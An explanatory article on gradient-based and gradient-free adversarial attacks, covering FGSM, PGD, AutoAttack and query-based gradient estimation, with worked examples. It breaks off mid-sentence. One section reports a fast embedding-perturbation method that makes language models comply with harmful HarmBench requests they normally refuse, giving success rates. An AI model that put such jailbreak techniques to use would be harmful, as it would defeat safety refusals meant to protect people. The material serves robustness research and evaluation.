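# Gradient-Based and Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks: How Gradients Are Computed, Estimated and Shared Between Models

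## What is an adversarial attack, and where do gradients come in?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change, usually small, to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The standard target is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture's pixel values and names what the picture shows. An attacker can often change the classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels "airliner" after such a change. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the practice evasion to distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training.

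Spam filters were an early target of adversarial attacks. According to NIST, two groups of researchers showed in 2004 that simple linear filters have adversarial examples, and in 2013 two other groups independently found a general method for making them that also worked on neural networks. The method is to define a quantity that measures how well the attack is working, compute its gradient (the list of its slopes, one for each input number), and use the gradient to decide how to change the input. Much of the later work on attacks either refines this method or looks for ways to attack when the gradient isn't available.

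### From a picture to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. It returns one score for each of its K classes, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. These raw scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. For these logits, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog.

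A high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. With K classes, a loss above ln K guarantees a mistake, because the true class has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have more. If the loss is below ln 2, the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer is correct. Between these values, the result depends on how the other classes divide the remaining probability. Attackers work with the loss because it responds to tiny changes in the input, whereas the predicted label stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary (the surface where one class overtakes another) and so has no slope to follow.

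The loss depends on the model's weights θ as well as on the input, so its full name is L(θ, x, y). Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts θ to bring the loss down, using the gradient with respect to the weights. An attack does the reverse. It holds θ fixed and adjusts x, using the input gradient

g = ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y),

which has one entry per input coordinate and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the weight gradient in training, supplies this one too.

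### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write δ for the change to the input. The basic untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do, is

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on which norm measures δ. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel may move by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, which favours altering a few pixels a lot. For images, pixel values must also stay within their legal range. None of these norms matches human eyesight especially well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to a person but large in ℓ2 distance.

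Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, the attack objective, but the sign causes a good deal of confusion. The gradient of −L is −g, so an attacker descending −L steps along +g, and the input moves to the same place under either description. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the standard multi-step attack as projected gradient descent (PGD) "on the negative loss function". Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, objects that the name is incorrect because the method climbs the loss. NIST describes PGD as minimising "the loss function", which is true of an untargeted attack only if that loss is the attack objective, −L.

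In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer t and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t), the loss the model would have if t were correct. Each step goes against the gradient of that loss, as in ordinary gradient descent. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks push the input in the same direction, because any probability one class loses goes to the other. With a thousand classes, the directions generally differ, and the targeted attack is harder because only one of the 999 wrong answers counts as a success.

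Some attacks look for the smallest δ that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) prefer the fixed budget in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, arguing that an example that fools one model with high confidence is more likely to fool a second. The choice affects how to read results, because some papers report the share of inputs whose label an attack changes at a given ε, while others report the typical size of the smallest change that works. These two measures are not directly comparable.

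### The steepest step

For a small δ the loss is nearly linear, and the first-order expansion gives

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is the inner product. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker's problem shrinks to making g·δ as large as the budget allows.

Take the ℓ2 norm first. The inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Length is capped at ε, so the best δ spends all of it and points along g:

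δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

Under the ℓ∞ norm each coordinate has its own allowance of ε, and using one coordinate's allowance takes nothing from another's. The attacker therefore moves every coordinate the full distance, upwards where g is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(g), with a gain of ε‖g‖₁.

This is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An ℓ1 constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes across all coordinates, so the best step changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope.

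For example, let g = (4, −3) and ε = 0.1. The best ℓ2 step is (0.08, −0.06), which raises the loss by 0.5. The best ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1), which raises it by 0.7, more than the ℓ2 step because the square of allowed changes extends further at its corners than the circle does. The best ℓ1 step is (0.1, 0), which raises it by 0.4.

For a single step under an ℓ∞ budget, using the sign of the gradient exactly solves the linearised problem. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the sign as a habit that practitioners adopted because it works, and add that the choice hardly matters in high dimensions. Their remark fits better when the attacker takes many small steps and pulls the input back inside the budget after each. Steps along the raw gradient are also valid there, and Cevher presents the sign version as the one practitioners prefer.

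An attacker who lacks the true gradient will step in some other direction. Let v be any vector of length one. A step of length ε along v changes the loss by

L(θ, x + εv, y) − L(θ, x, y) ≈ ε ‖g‖₂ cos(v, g).

A small step 60 degrees away from the gradient still raises the loss about half as much as a step of the same size along it. A step at a right angle has no effect to first order, and a step at more than 90 degrees lowers the loss. Random directions do badly because, in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d in size. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) uses Inception v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input coordinates. For that classifier, a random step typically changes the loss by roughly 1/500 as much as a step along the gradient, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. This is why random noise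 seldom fools a classifier, even when the noise is as large as an adversarial perturbation.

The same formula applies whether v is an estimate of g built from queries or the gradient of another model. In the first case, the cosine measures how good the estimate is, and Ilyas and colleagues define the estimation problem in these terms, as finding the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with g. In the second case, the cosine measures how much of the attack carries over to the target. Demontis and colleagues derive this for ℓ2 steps, showing that the gain from the other model's gradient, divided by the gain from the target's own, equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

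All of this holds only while the loss is close to linear. If the input gradient changes by at most β per unit of ℓ2 distance (a condition called smoothness), the first-order expansion is off by at most βε²/2 for a step of length ε. The predicted gain grows with ε and the possible error with ε², so a small enough step increases the loss whenever its cosine with the gradient is positive. Larger steps have no such guarantee, which makes the gradient a much poorer guide to where the best adversarial example lies. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points within the budget and found some successful perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image was negative. The correlation with that gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew.

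### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can have such a large effect. Let the score be w·x, where a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The change δ = ε sign(w) raises the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the n weights have average magnitude m, this increase equals εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

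In their demonstration on a large image network, ε was 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image. If every weight in a linear model has magnitude 0.01, this ε moves the score by a negligible 0.007 with 100 inputs, but by about 10.5 with 150,528 inputs. In a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds of one class over the other by more than 30,000. Random changes of the same size to 150,528 inputs mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by about 0.03.

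The change per pixel needed to reverse a linear score depends on the size of the original score relative to ‖w‖₁, not on the dimension n alone. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change that exactly reverses the score: every coordinate moves by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁, in the direction that opposes the score's current sign. If the scores of natural images grew in proportion to n, as ‖w‖₁ does, the required change per pixel would never shrink. It shrinks when positive and negative contributions to w·x largely cancel, so that the score grows only like √n. The attacker's changes do not cancel, because they all push the score in the same direction.

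Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. After a sign step with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. For this model, the sign step is the worst possible perturbation within the budget, because the gradient of a linear score has the same direction everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks are vulnerable to the same attack because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

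### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds a useful direction depends on their access to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights and can run backpropagation. With score access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the probabilities or the loss, and with label-only access, just the predicted class. Sometimes the attacker cannot query the target at all. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, give the example of someone who writes malware to evade a detector running on a victim's machine. The attacker must then make an example for a surrogate model of their own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

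Real services do not always fit these levels. Many return scores for only the few most likely classes, which falls between score and label-only access, and Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that setting. The term "black-box" covers everything short of inside knowledge, so it gives little information about what the attacker can observe. For this reason, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use into gradient-based, score-based, transfer-based and decision-based (their term for label-only).

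| Access | What the attacker has | Kinds of attack available |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights | Gradient-based, and all those below |
| Score | Probabilities or loss for chosen inputs | Gradient-estimating, direct search |
| Label-only | Predicted class for chosen inputs | Gradient-estimating, direct search |
| Surrogate only | A model of the attacker's own | Gradient-based on the surrogate, then transfer |

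The right-hand column sorts attacks by method, and attacks with the same access can use different methods. A gradient-based attack computes its gradient by backpropagation. A gradient-estimating attack approximates the gradient from queries and follows the estimate. Direct search tries changes and keeps the ones that help, without estimating a gradient. Some score-based attacks use direct search, although Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that score-based attacks in essence estimate the gradient numerically. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one, LocalSearch, which alters a few pixels at a time and keeps whichever image has the lowest probability for the original label. The paper's two decision-based examples also differ in method. HopSkipJumpAttack uses random samples to estimate a gradient at the decision boundary, while the Boundary Attack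 takes random steps along the boundary and accepts any that keep the image misclassified and bring it closer to the original.

Papers use the term "gradient-free" in two ways. Many apply it to every attack that does not backpropagate through the target, which includes both gradient estimation and direct search. Suya and colleagues use it only for direct search and list gradient estimation separately. The wider sense is more convenient because "direct search" already names the narrower class, but the meaning of a claim that gradient-free attacks outperform another method depends on which definition the paper uses.

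## How does an attacker who has the model compute the gradient?

An attacker with white-box access computes the input gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the loss back to the input. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand.

### Backpropagation on a small network

The input is x = (1, 2). Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights (1, −1) for the first unit and (0.5, 1) for the second, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights (2, −1) combine the two results into a score s. The sign of s gives the predicted class, +1 or −1, and the true label is y = −1. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−ys)), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

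The forward pass computes the loss:

1. The weighted sums are 1·1 − 1·2 = −1 and 0.5·1 + 1·2 = 2.5.
2. The ReLU turns these into 0 and 2.5.
3. The score is 2·0 − 1·2.5 = −2.5.
4. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−2.5)) ≈ 0.079.

The model is right, and it gives the true class a probability of 92%. The backward pass then visits the same steps in reverse order, asking at each one how fast the loss would rise if that quantity rose:

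1. For the score, the slope is 1/(1 + exp(2.5)) ≈ 0.076.
2. For the hidden units' outputs, multiply by the output weights, which gives 0.152 and −0.076.
3. For the weighted sums, multiply by the slope of each ReLU. The first unit is off, so its slope is 0, and the second is on, so its slope is 1. This leaves 0 and −0.076.
4. For the inputs, multiply each unit's number by that unit's weights and add: 0·(1, −1) − 0.076·(0.5, 1) ≈ (−0.038, −0.076).

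Both entries of the gradient are negative, so the attacker should lower both inputs to raise the loss. A sign step with ε = 0.5 moves the input to (0.5, 1.5). The linear approximation predicts a new loss of 0.079 + 0.5 × (0.038 + 0.076) ≈ 0.136, but the true value is 0.160. The prediction is too low because the logistic loss gets steeper as the score rises from −2.5 to −1.75. The model still classifies the input correctly and assigns the right class a probability of 85%.

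### Why one backward pass is enough

The forward pass multiplies by each weight once, and so does the backward pass. Computing the gradient with respect to the input therefore takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, plus some memory to record which ReLUs were active. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time would take 150,528 extra forward passes for a 224 by 224 colour image.

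The saving comes from the order of multiplication. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, write the input gradient of an n-layer network as a product:

∇ₓL = M₁ M₂ … M_{n−1} W_n (∂L/∂z)

Here W_n holds the last layer's weights, each M combines a layer's weights with its ReLU slopes, and ∂L/∂z holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits. ∂L/∂z is a vector because the loss is a single number. Backpropagation starts with this vector, so every step multiplies a matrix by a vector. With layers of 1,000 units, that takes a million multiplications per layer. Multiplying the matrices together first would take a billion. All the partial derivatives share the same calculation from the loss back to the first hidden layer and differ only in the last multiplication.

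One backward pass is enough only when the attacker is differentiating a single number. Computing a separate gradient for each of K logits takes about K backward passes, which is a lot of computation when there are a thousand classes.

### A single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, ε sign(g), so it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Earlier attacks ran a slower numerical optimiser for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 against a deep network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After they trained the network on such images, its error rate under the same attack fell to 17.9%. This method, called adversarial training, is still the basis of the strongest defences.

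Two theoretical results help explain why such a crude step works on undefended networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies fully connected networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d (ignoring logarithmic factors) reverses the answer for nearly all such networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters. A single gradient step of constant ℓ2 length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights.

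For a typical input, whose entries are mostly well away from zero, that constant length is again of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the best possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order. With d = 150,528 entries, 1/√d is about 0.3%, so the change is about 0.3% of the image's length times a constant that depends on the architecture and is not specified in the theorem.

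The core of the proof is short. With high probability, three things hold for a random network:

- The output is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient of the output has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays above 2C/3 along the whole path. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign must have flipped. This argument applies to a path that follows the gradient continuously, and Daniely and Mehalel need a more technical version for the single step. The third fact is the most useful to an attacker, because the direction of the gradient at the starting point remains useful all the way to the adversarial example.

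The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds there too. More importantly, it assumes that the weights are random, as they are before training. It therefore shows that a network can be fragile without having learned anything, but it does not cover trained networks, including defended ones. The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with every image scaled to length 28. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away.

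### Many steps and random restarts

In a small network, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide. In the worked example with a larger budget, ε = 1.2, the sign step leads to (−0.2, 0.8), where the score is −0.7 and the model still classifies the input correctly. Further steps cannot help, because this point is a corner of the allowed square and the gradient there still points outwards. But the model misclassifies another corner, (2.2, 0.8), where the score is 2·1.4 − 1.9 = 0.9. The gradient at the original input does not reflect this route, which runs through the hidden unit that is switched off there.

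Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a smaller step size η, recomputing the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

The projection P returns the input to the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips every coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the legal pixel range. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the region, repeats the run from several such points, and succeeds if any run does. In the small network, the first hidden unit is on in about 17% of the allowed square, and the gradient leads from anywhere in that part to the corner that fools the model. A single random start therefore succeeds about 17% of the time and at least one of twenty succeeds about 98% of the time, whereas PGD from the original input never succeeds.

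An attacker can also get past a switched-off unit by ignoring the ReLU slopes in the backward pass. Yiwen Guo and colleagues introduced this method, linear backpropagation, in 2020 to make adversarial examples that transfer better. Li and colleagues, including Guo, later analysed it. In the small network, it gives (0.114, −0.228) in place of the true gradient, and a single sign step of 1.2 in that direction fools the model. With a step of 0.5, however, the loss rises only to 0.100, compared with 0.160 for the true gradient.

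Li and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks with random weights, linear backpropagation ends at least as close on average to the best adversarial input as ordinary backpropagation does after the same number of small steps. Some of this advantage may come from taking longer steps, because linear backpropagation produces a longer gradient on average and the theorem assumes that step size is proportional to the gradient's length.

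Researchers who test defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the paper that introduced the standard form of PGD also popularised this measure. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so a weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. Much of the later work on PGD has tried to remove causes of such failures.

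### Why the gradient vanishes on confident predictions

One reason lies in the cross-entropy loss, whose input gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i.

When the model is nearly certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny. A sign step ignores the gradient's length, so this matters only if the computer rounds the terms to zero. Suppose the owner of the small network multiplies its output weights by 100. Every prediction stays the same, but the score becomes −250 and the slope of the loss falls to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The usual 32-bit format stores a number that small as zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never changes the input.

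Rounding distorts the gradient well before that point. If the true class's logit leads all the others by more than about 17 to 20, p_y rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the first term of the gradient becomes zero. The small terms for the other classes can stay nonzero, so the computed gradient raises their logits without lowering the true class's logit.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD hardly reduced its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective.

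Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a loss in 2017 that avoids probabilities altogether. Their margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes confident. If a model given a picture of a cat outputs logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the loss −100, so extreme scaling can still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture, the DLR loss is −0.5 at either scale.

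*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cross-entropy loss and rescales the logits instead. The number format limits how large the rounding error can be, so the relative error is smallest when the useful part of the gradient is largest. The method multiplies all the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest, and treats that factor as a constant during backpropagation. Before each step, it chooses t to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, the best t for an attack that has not yet succeeded is about 1.28. A 2023 version of the method fixed t at 1 based on experiments, and the 2025 version improves on it only slightly.

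The table gives robust accuracy for three defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD ran for 100 steps with each loss. The last column shows the result of AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with at least 4,900 steps in total.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, large network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
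| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Croce and Hein found that the gradients of the defence in the second row were zero. Any loss that avoids the numerical problem cuts that defence's measured accuracy by more than 30 points. The first row is less clear evidence of floating-point error, because rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class gets. This would alter the direction of the gradient even with perfect numerical precision.

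In the third row, all four losses leave a gap of at least seven points, so something other than numerical error must be weakening the attack. Croce and Hein's results suggest that the choice of target matters here. On another MMA-trained network, an untargeted DLR attack left robust accuracy at 50.3%, while targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 41.7%.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

The step size is another common cause of failure. Croce and Hein point out that standard PGD keeps η fixed, takes no account of how many steps remain, and does not react when progress stops. They observed that the loss levels off after a few steps unless η is extremely small, and that very small steps do not give better results. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and adds some of the previous movement to each new step. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size in either of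 two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores during the long first period and refines what it has found during the shorter later ones.

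Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was modest. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the most reliable version of PGD. Switching that version of PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR lowered the average by more than four points, so on these models the loss mattered more than the step size.

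They then combined two forms of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack:

| Part | What it does | Uses backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 steps | Yes |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | Targeted runs at nine wrong classes, 100 steps each | Yes |
| FAB | Targeted runs at nine wrong classes, looking for the smallest change that works | Yes |
| Square Attack | One random search of 5,000 queries, using only the model's scores | No |

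An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without adjusting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Different attacks could give very different results on the same model. On one model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89.5%, while the DLR version reduced it to zero.

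AutoAttack remains the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences. Some researchers run a reduced version to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which matters when comparing closely ranked defences.

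Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to AutoAttack's design because it tests a single ε, doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, and uses a fixed amount of computation. When they varied ε under an ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They propose attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, because one run then gives robust accuracy at every ε. They also measure how close each attack comes to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, where 100% means it matches that result at every ε.

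AutoAttack scored at least 98.3% on this measure under ℓ∞ budgets, but as little as 93.7% under ℓ2, on the 13 defences that Scionis and colleagues had set aside for testing. Their own combination of attacks did at least as well on 10 of the 13 under ℓ∞ and on 12 under ℓ2. The gains under ℓ∞ were all below one point, and the team had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten values of ε, so these gains deserve little weight. The unstable rankings are the more serious criticism. Even a perfect attack would not stabilise them, because one defence can be better than another at small ε and worse at large ε.

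AutoAttack can also fail when backpropagation works correctly, because the loss it differentiates may not measure whether the attack has succeeded. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each class a "dummy" twin. Training steers adversarial images of a cat towards the dummy-cat class, and the model then reports dummy-cat as cat. An attack that only pushes the cat logit below some other logit will usually raise dummy-cat, which leaves the final answer unchanged. The paper introduces a loss that pushes down both the true class and its twin, and robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% with this loss.

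### Predicting the gradient

All these attacks pay for a backward pass at every step. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace it with a guess. They first run ordinary backpropagation on a set of training prompts for a language model. At each position in the text, they record the activations h at one intermediate layer and the direction of the input gradient. They then fit a linear map from one to the other by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. To attack a new prompt, they run the model only as far as that layer, compute

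ĝ = Ah + b,

and take a sign step along ĝ. The inputs they perturb are embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text inside the model.

The theoretical argument for a linear map comes from very wide networks. Under idealised assumptions, the activations and input gradients of these networks are jointly Gaussian, so the best prediction of one from the other is linear. Real language models do not meet these assumptions exactly, so the accuracy of a linear prediction has to be measured experimentally.

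Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using only requests the model normally refused. An attack succeeded if the model complied. On Qwen3-4B, prediction raised FGSM from 5.1 to 60.5 attempts per second. Skipping the backward pass alone would save roughly half to two-thirds of the work, so much of this twelvefold gain must come from stopping the forward pass early. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%.

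The loss of strength was much greater over many steps:

| Model | One step, exact gradient | One step, predicted | Ten steps, exact gradient | Ten steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

Ten-step attacks succeeded about three times as often as one-step attacks when they used exact gradients, but with predicted gradients the extra steps helped on only one of the three models. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors build up from step to step. Predicted gradients are therefore useful for generating many adversarial examples with little computation, for instance to train a model on them, but they are a poor way to test whether a particular input can withstand attack.

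Fitting the map also takes time. In one experiment it took between 159 and 260 seconds, which the faster attack made up only after 1,280 to 2,113 attempts. The map is specific to one model, layer, objective and kind of prompt, and may need to be fitted again if any of these changes. Errors in the prediction do less harm when the attacker checks each change before accepting it. In an attack that swaps pieces of text, Ciosek and colleagues used the predicted gradient only to shortlist replacements, then chose among them by computing the exact loss. On Qwen2.5-3B, 50.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 49.4% when backpropagation supplied the shortlist, and the number of successes per second roughly doubled.

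## How can a gradient be estimated from the model's output scores?

An attacker with score access can compute the cross-entropy loss at any input from a single query. The attacker can also compute the margin loss, because the log-probabilities equal the logits up to a constant shared by all classes, which cancels when one class's log-probability is subtracted from another's. The attacker then estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at nearby inputs.

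### One coordinate at a time

The oldest way to do this is with finite differences. Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and let h be a small step. The one-sided version compares the loss after a step with the loss at the starting point:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + h e_i) − L(x)) / h

The central version steps both ways:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + h e_i) − L(x − h e_i)) / (2h)

The one-sided estimate has an error of about h/2 times the loss's second derivative, because the loss's curvature affects the measured slope. This curvature term cancels in the central estimate, leaving an error of about h²/6 times the third derivative. Halving h therefore halves the one-sided error and quarters the central one. A full gradient takes d + 1 queries with the one-sided estimate, which reuses L(x) for every coordinate, and 2d with the central estimate.

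For the small network with input (1, 2), a step of h = 0.1 gives these results:

| Method | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.0379 | −0.0759 | None |
| One-sided difference | −0.0371 | −0.0725 | 3 |
| Central difference | −0.0379 | −0.0760 | 4 |

Both estimates have the right signs, and a sign step uses only the signs. However, central differences take two queries per input. One gradient for the Inception v3 classifier, which has 268,203 inputs, therefore takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

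### Random directions

The attacker can also move every coordinate at once, along a random direction u. The central difference along u is approximately g·u, the slope of the loss in that direction. One number cannot reveal d separate slopes, but multiplying it by u gives a vector that is correct on average. Suppose the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The i-th entry of (g·u)u is

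g_i u_i² + Σ_{j≠i} g_j u_j u_i.

The average of u_i² is 1 and the average of u_j u_i is 0, so the whole expression averages to g_i.

In the small network, we can set each entry of u to +1 or −1 and again take steps of 0.1. The slope along (1, 1) is −0.114, so the estimate is (−0.114, −0.114). The slope along (1, −1) is 0.038, so the estimate is (0.038, −0.038). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, but their average, (−0.038, −0.076), matches it to three decimals.

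This saves no queries when there are only two inputs, because central differences also need just two pairs of queries. With 268,203 inputs, the attacker can stop after a few dozen pairs and step along a rough estimate of the gradient. For a fixed number of pairs, the estimate gets rougher as the number of inputs grows.

### The smoothed loss

The argument so far treats the loss as a straight line over the length of the step. For Gaussian directions there is an exact result that does not need this assumption. Define the smoothed loss as the average of L over Gaussian noise around x:

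L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu)], with u drawn from N(0, I).

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an average as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original function. Its gradient follows in four steps:

1. Let z = x + σu be the point the attacker queries. It has a Gaussian density φ(z − x) centred on x, so L_σ(x) = ∫ L(z) φ(z − x) dz.
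2. In this integral x appears only in the density, so differentiating with respect to x never requires a derivative of L.
3. The gradient of the density is φ(z − x)(z − x)/σ², which equals φ(z − x) u/σ.
4. Putting this back into the integral gives ∇L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu) u] / σ.

The attacker can subtract L(x) inside the average without changing the result, because u averages to zero. And since u and −u are equally likely, the attacker can also query both. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) sets out the three equivalent forms:

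∇L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu) u] / σ
= E[(L(x + σu) − L(x)) u] / σ
= E[(L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) u] / (2σ)

These forms have the same average but very different spreads. In the small network L(x) is 0.079. With σ = 0.001, the form without subtraction produces entries of typical size 79, while the true gradient has length 0.085. The attacker would need several hundred thousand samples to average that noise down to the size of the gradient. In the other two forms the large constant cancels. The paired form, which statisticians call antithetic sampling, also cancels the curvature. With n pairs, the estimate is

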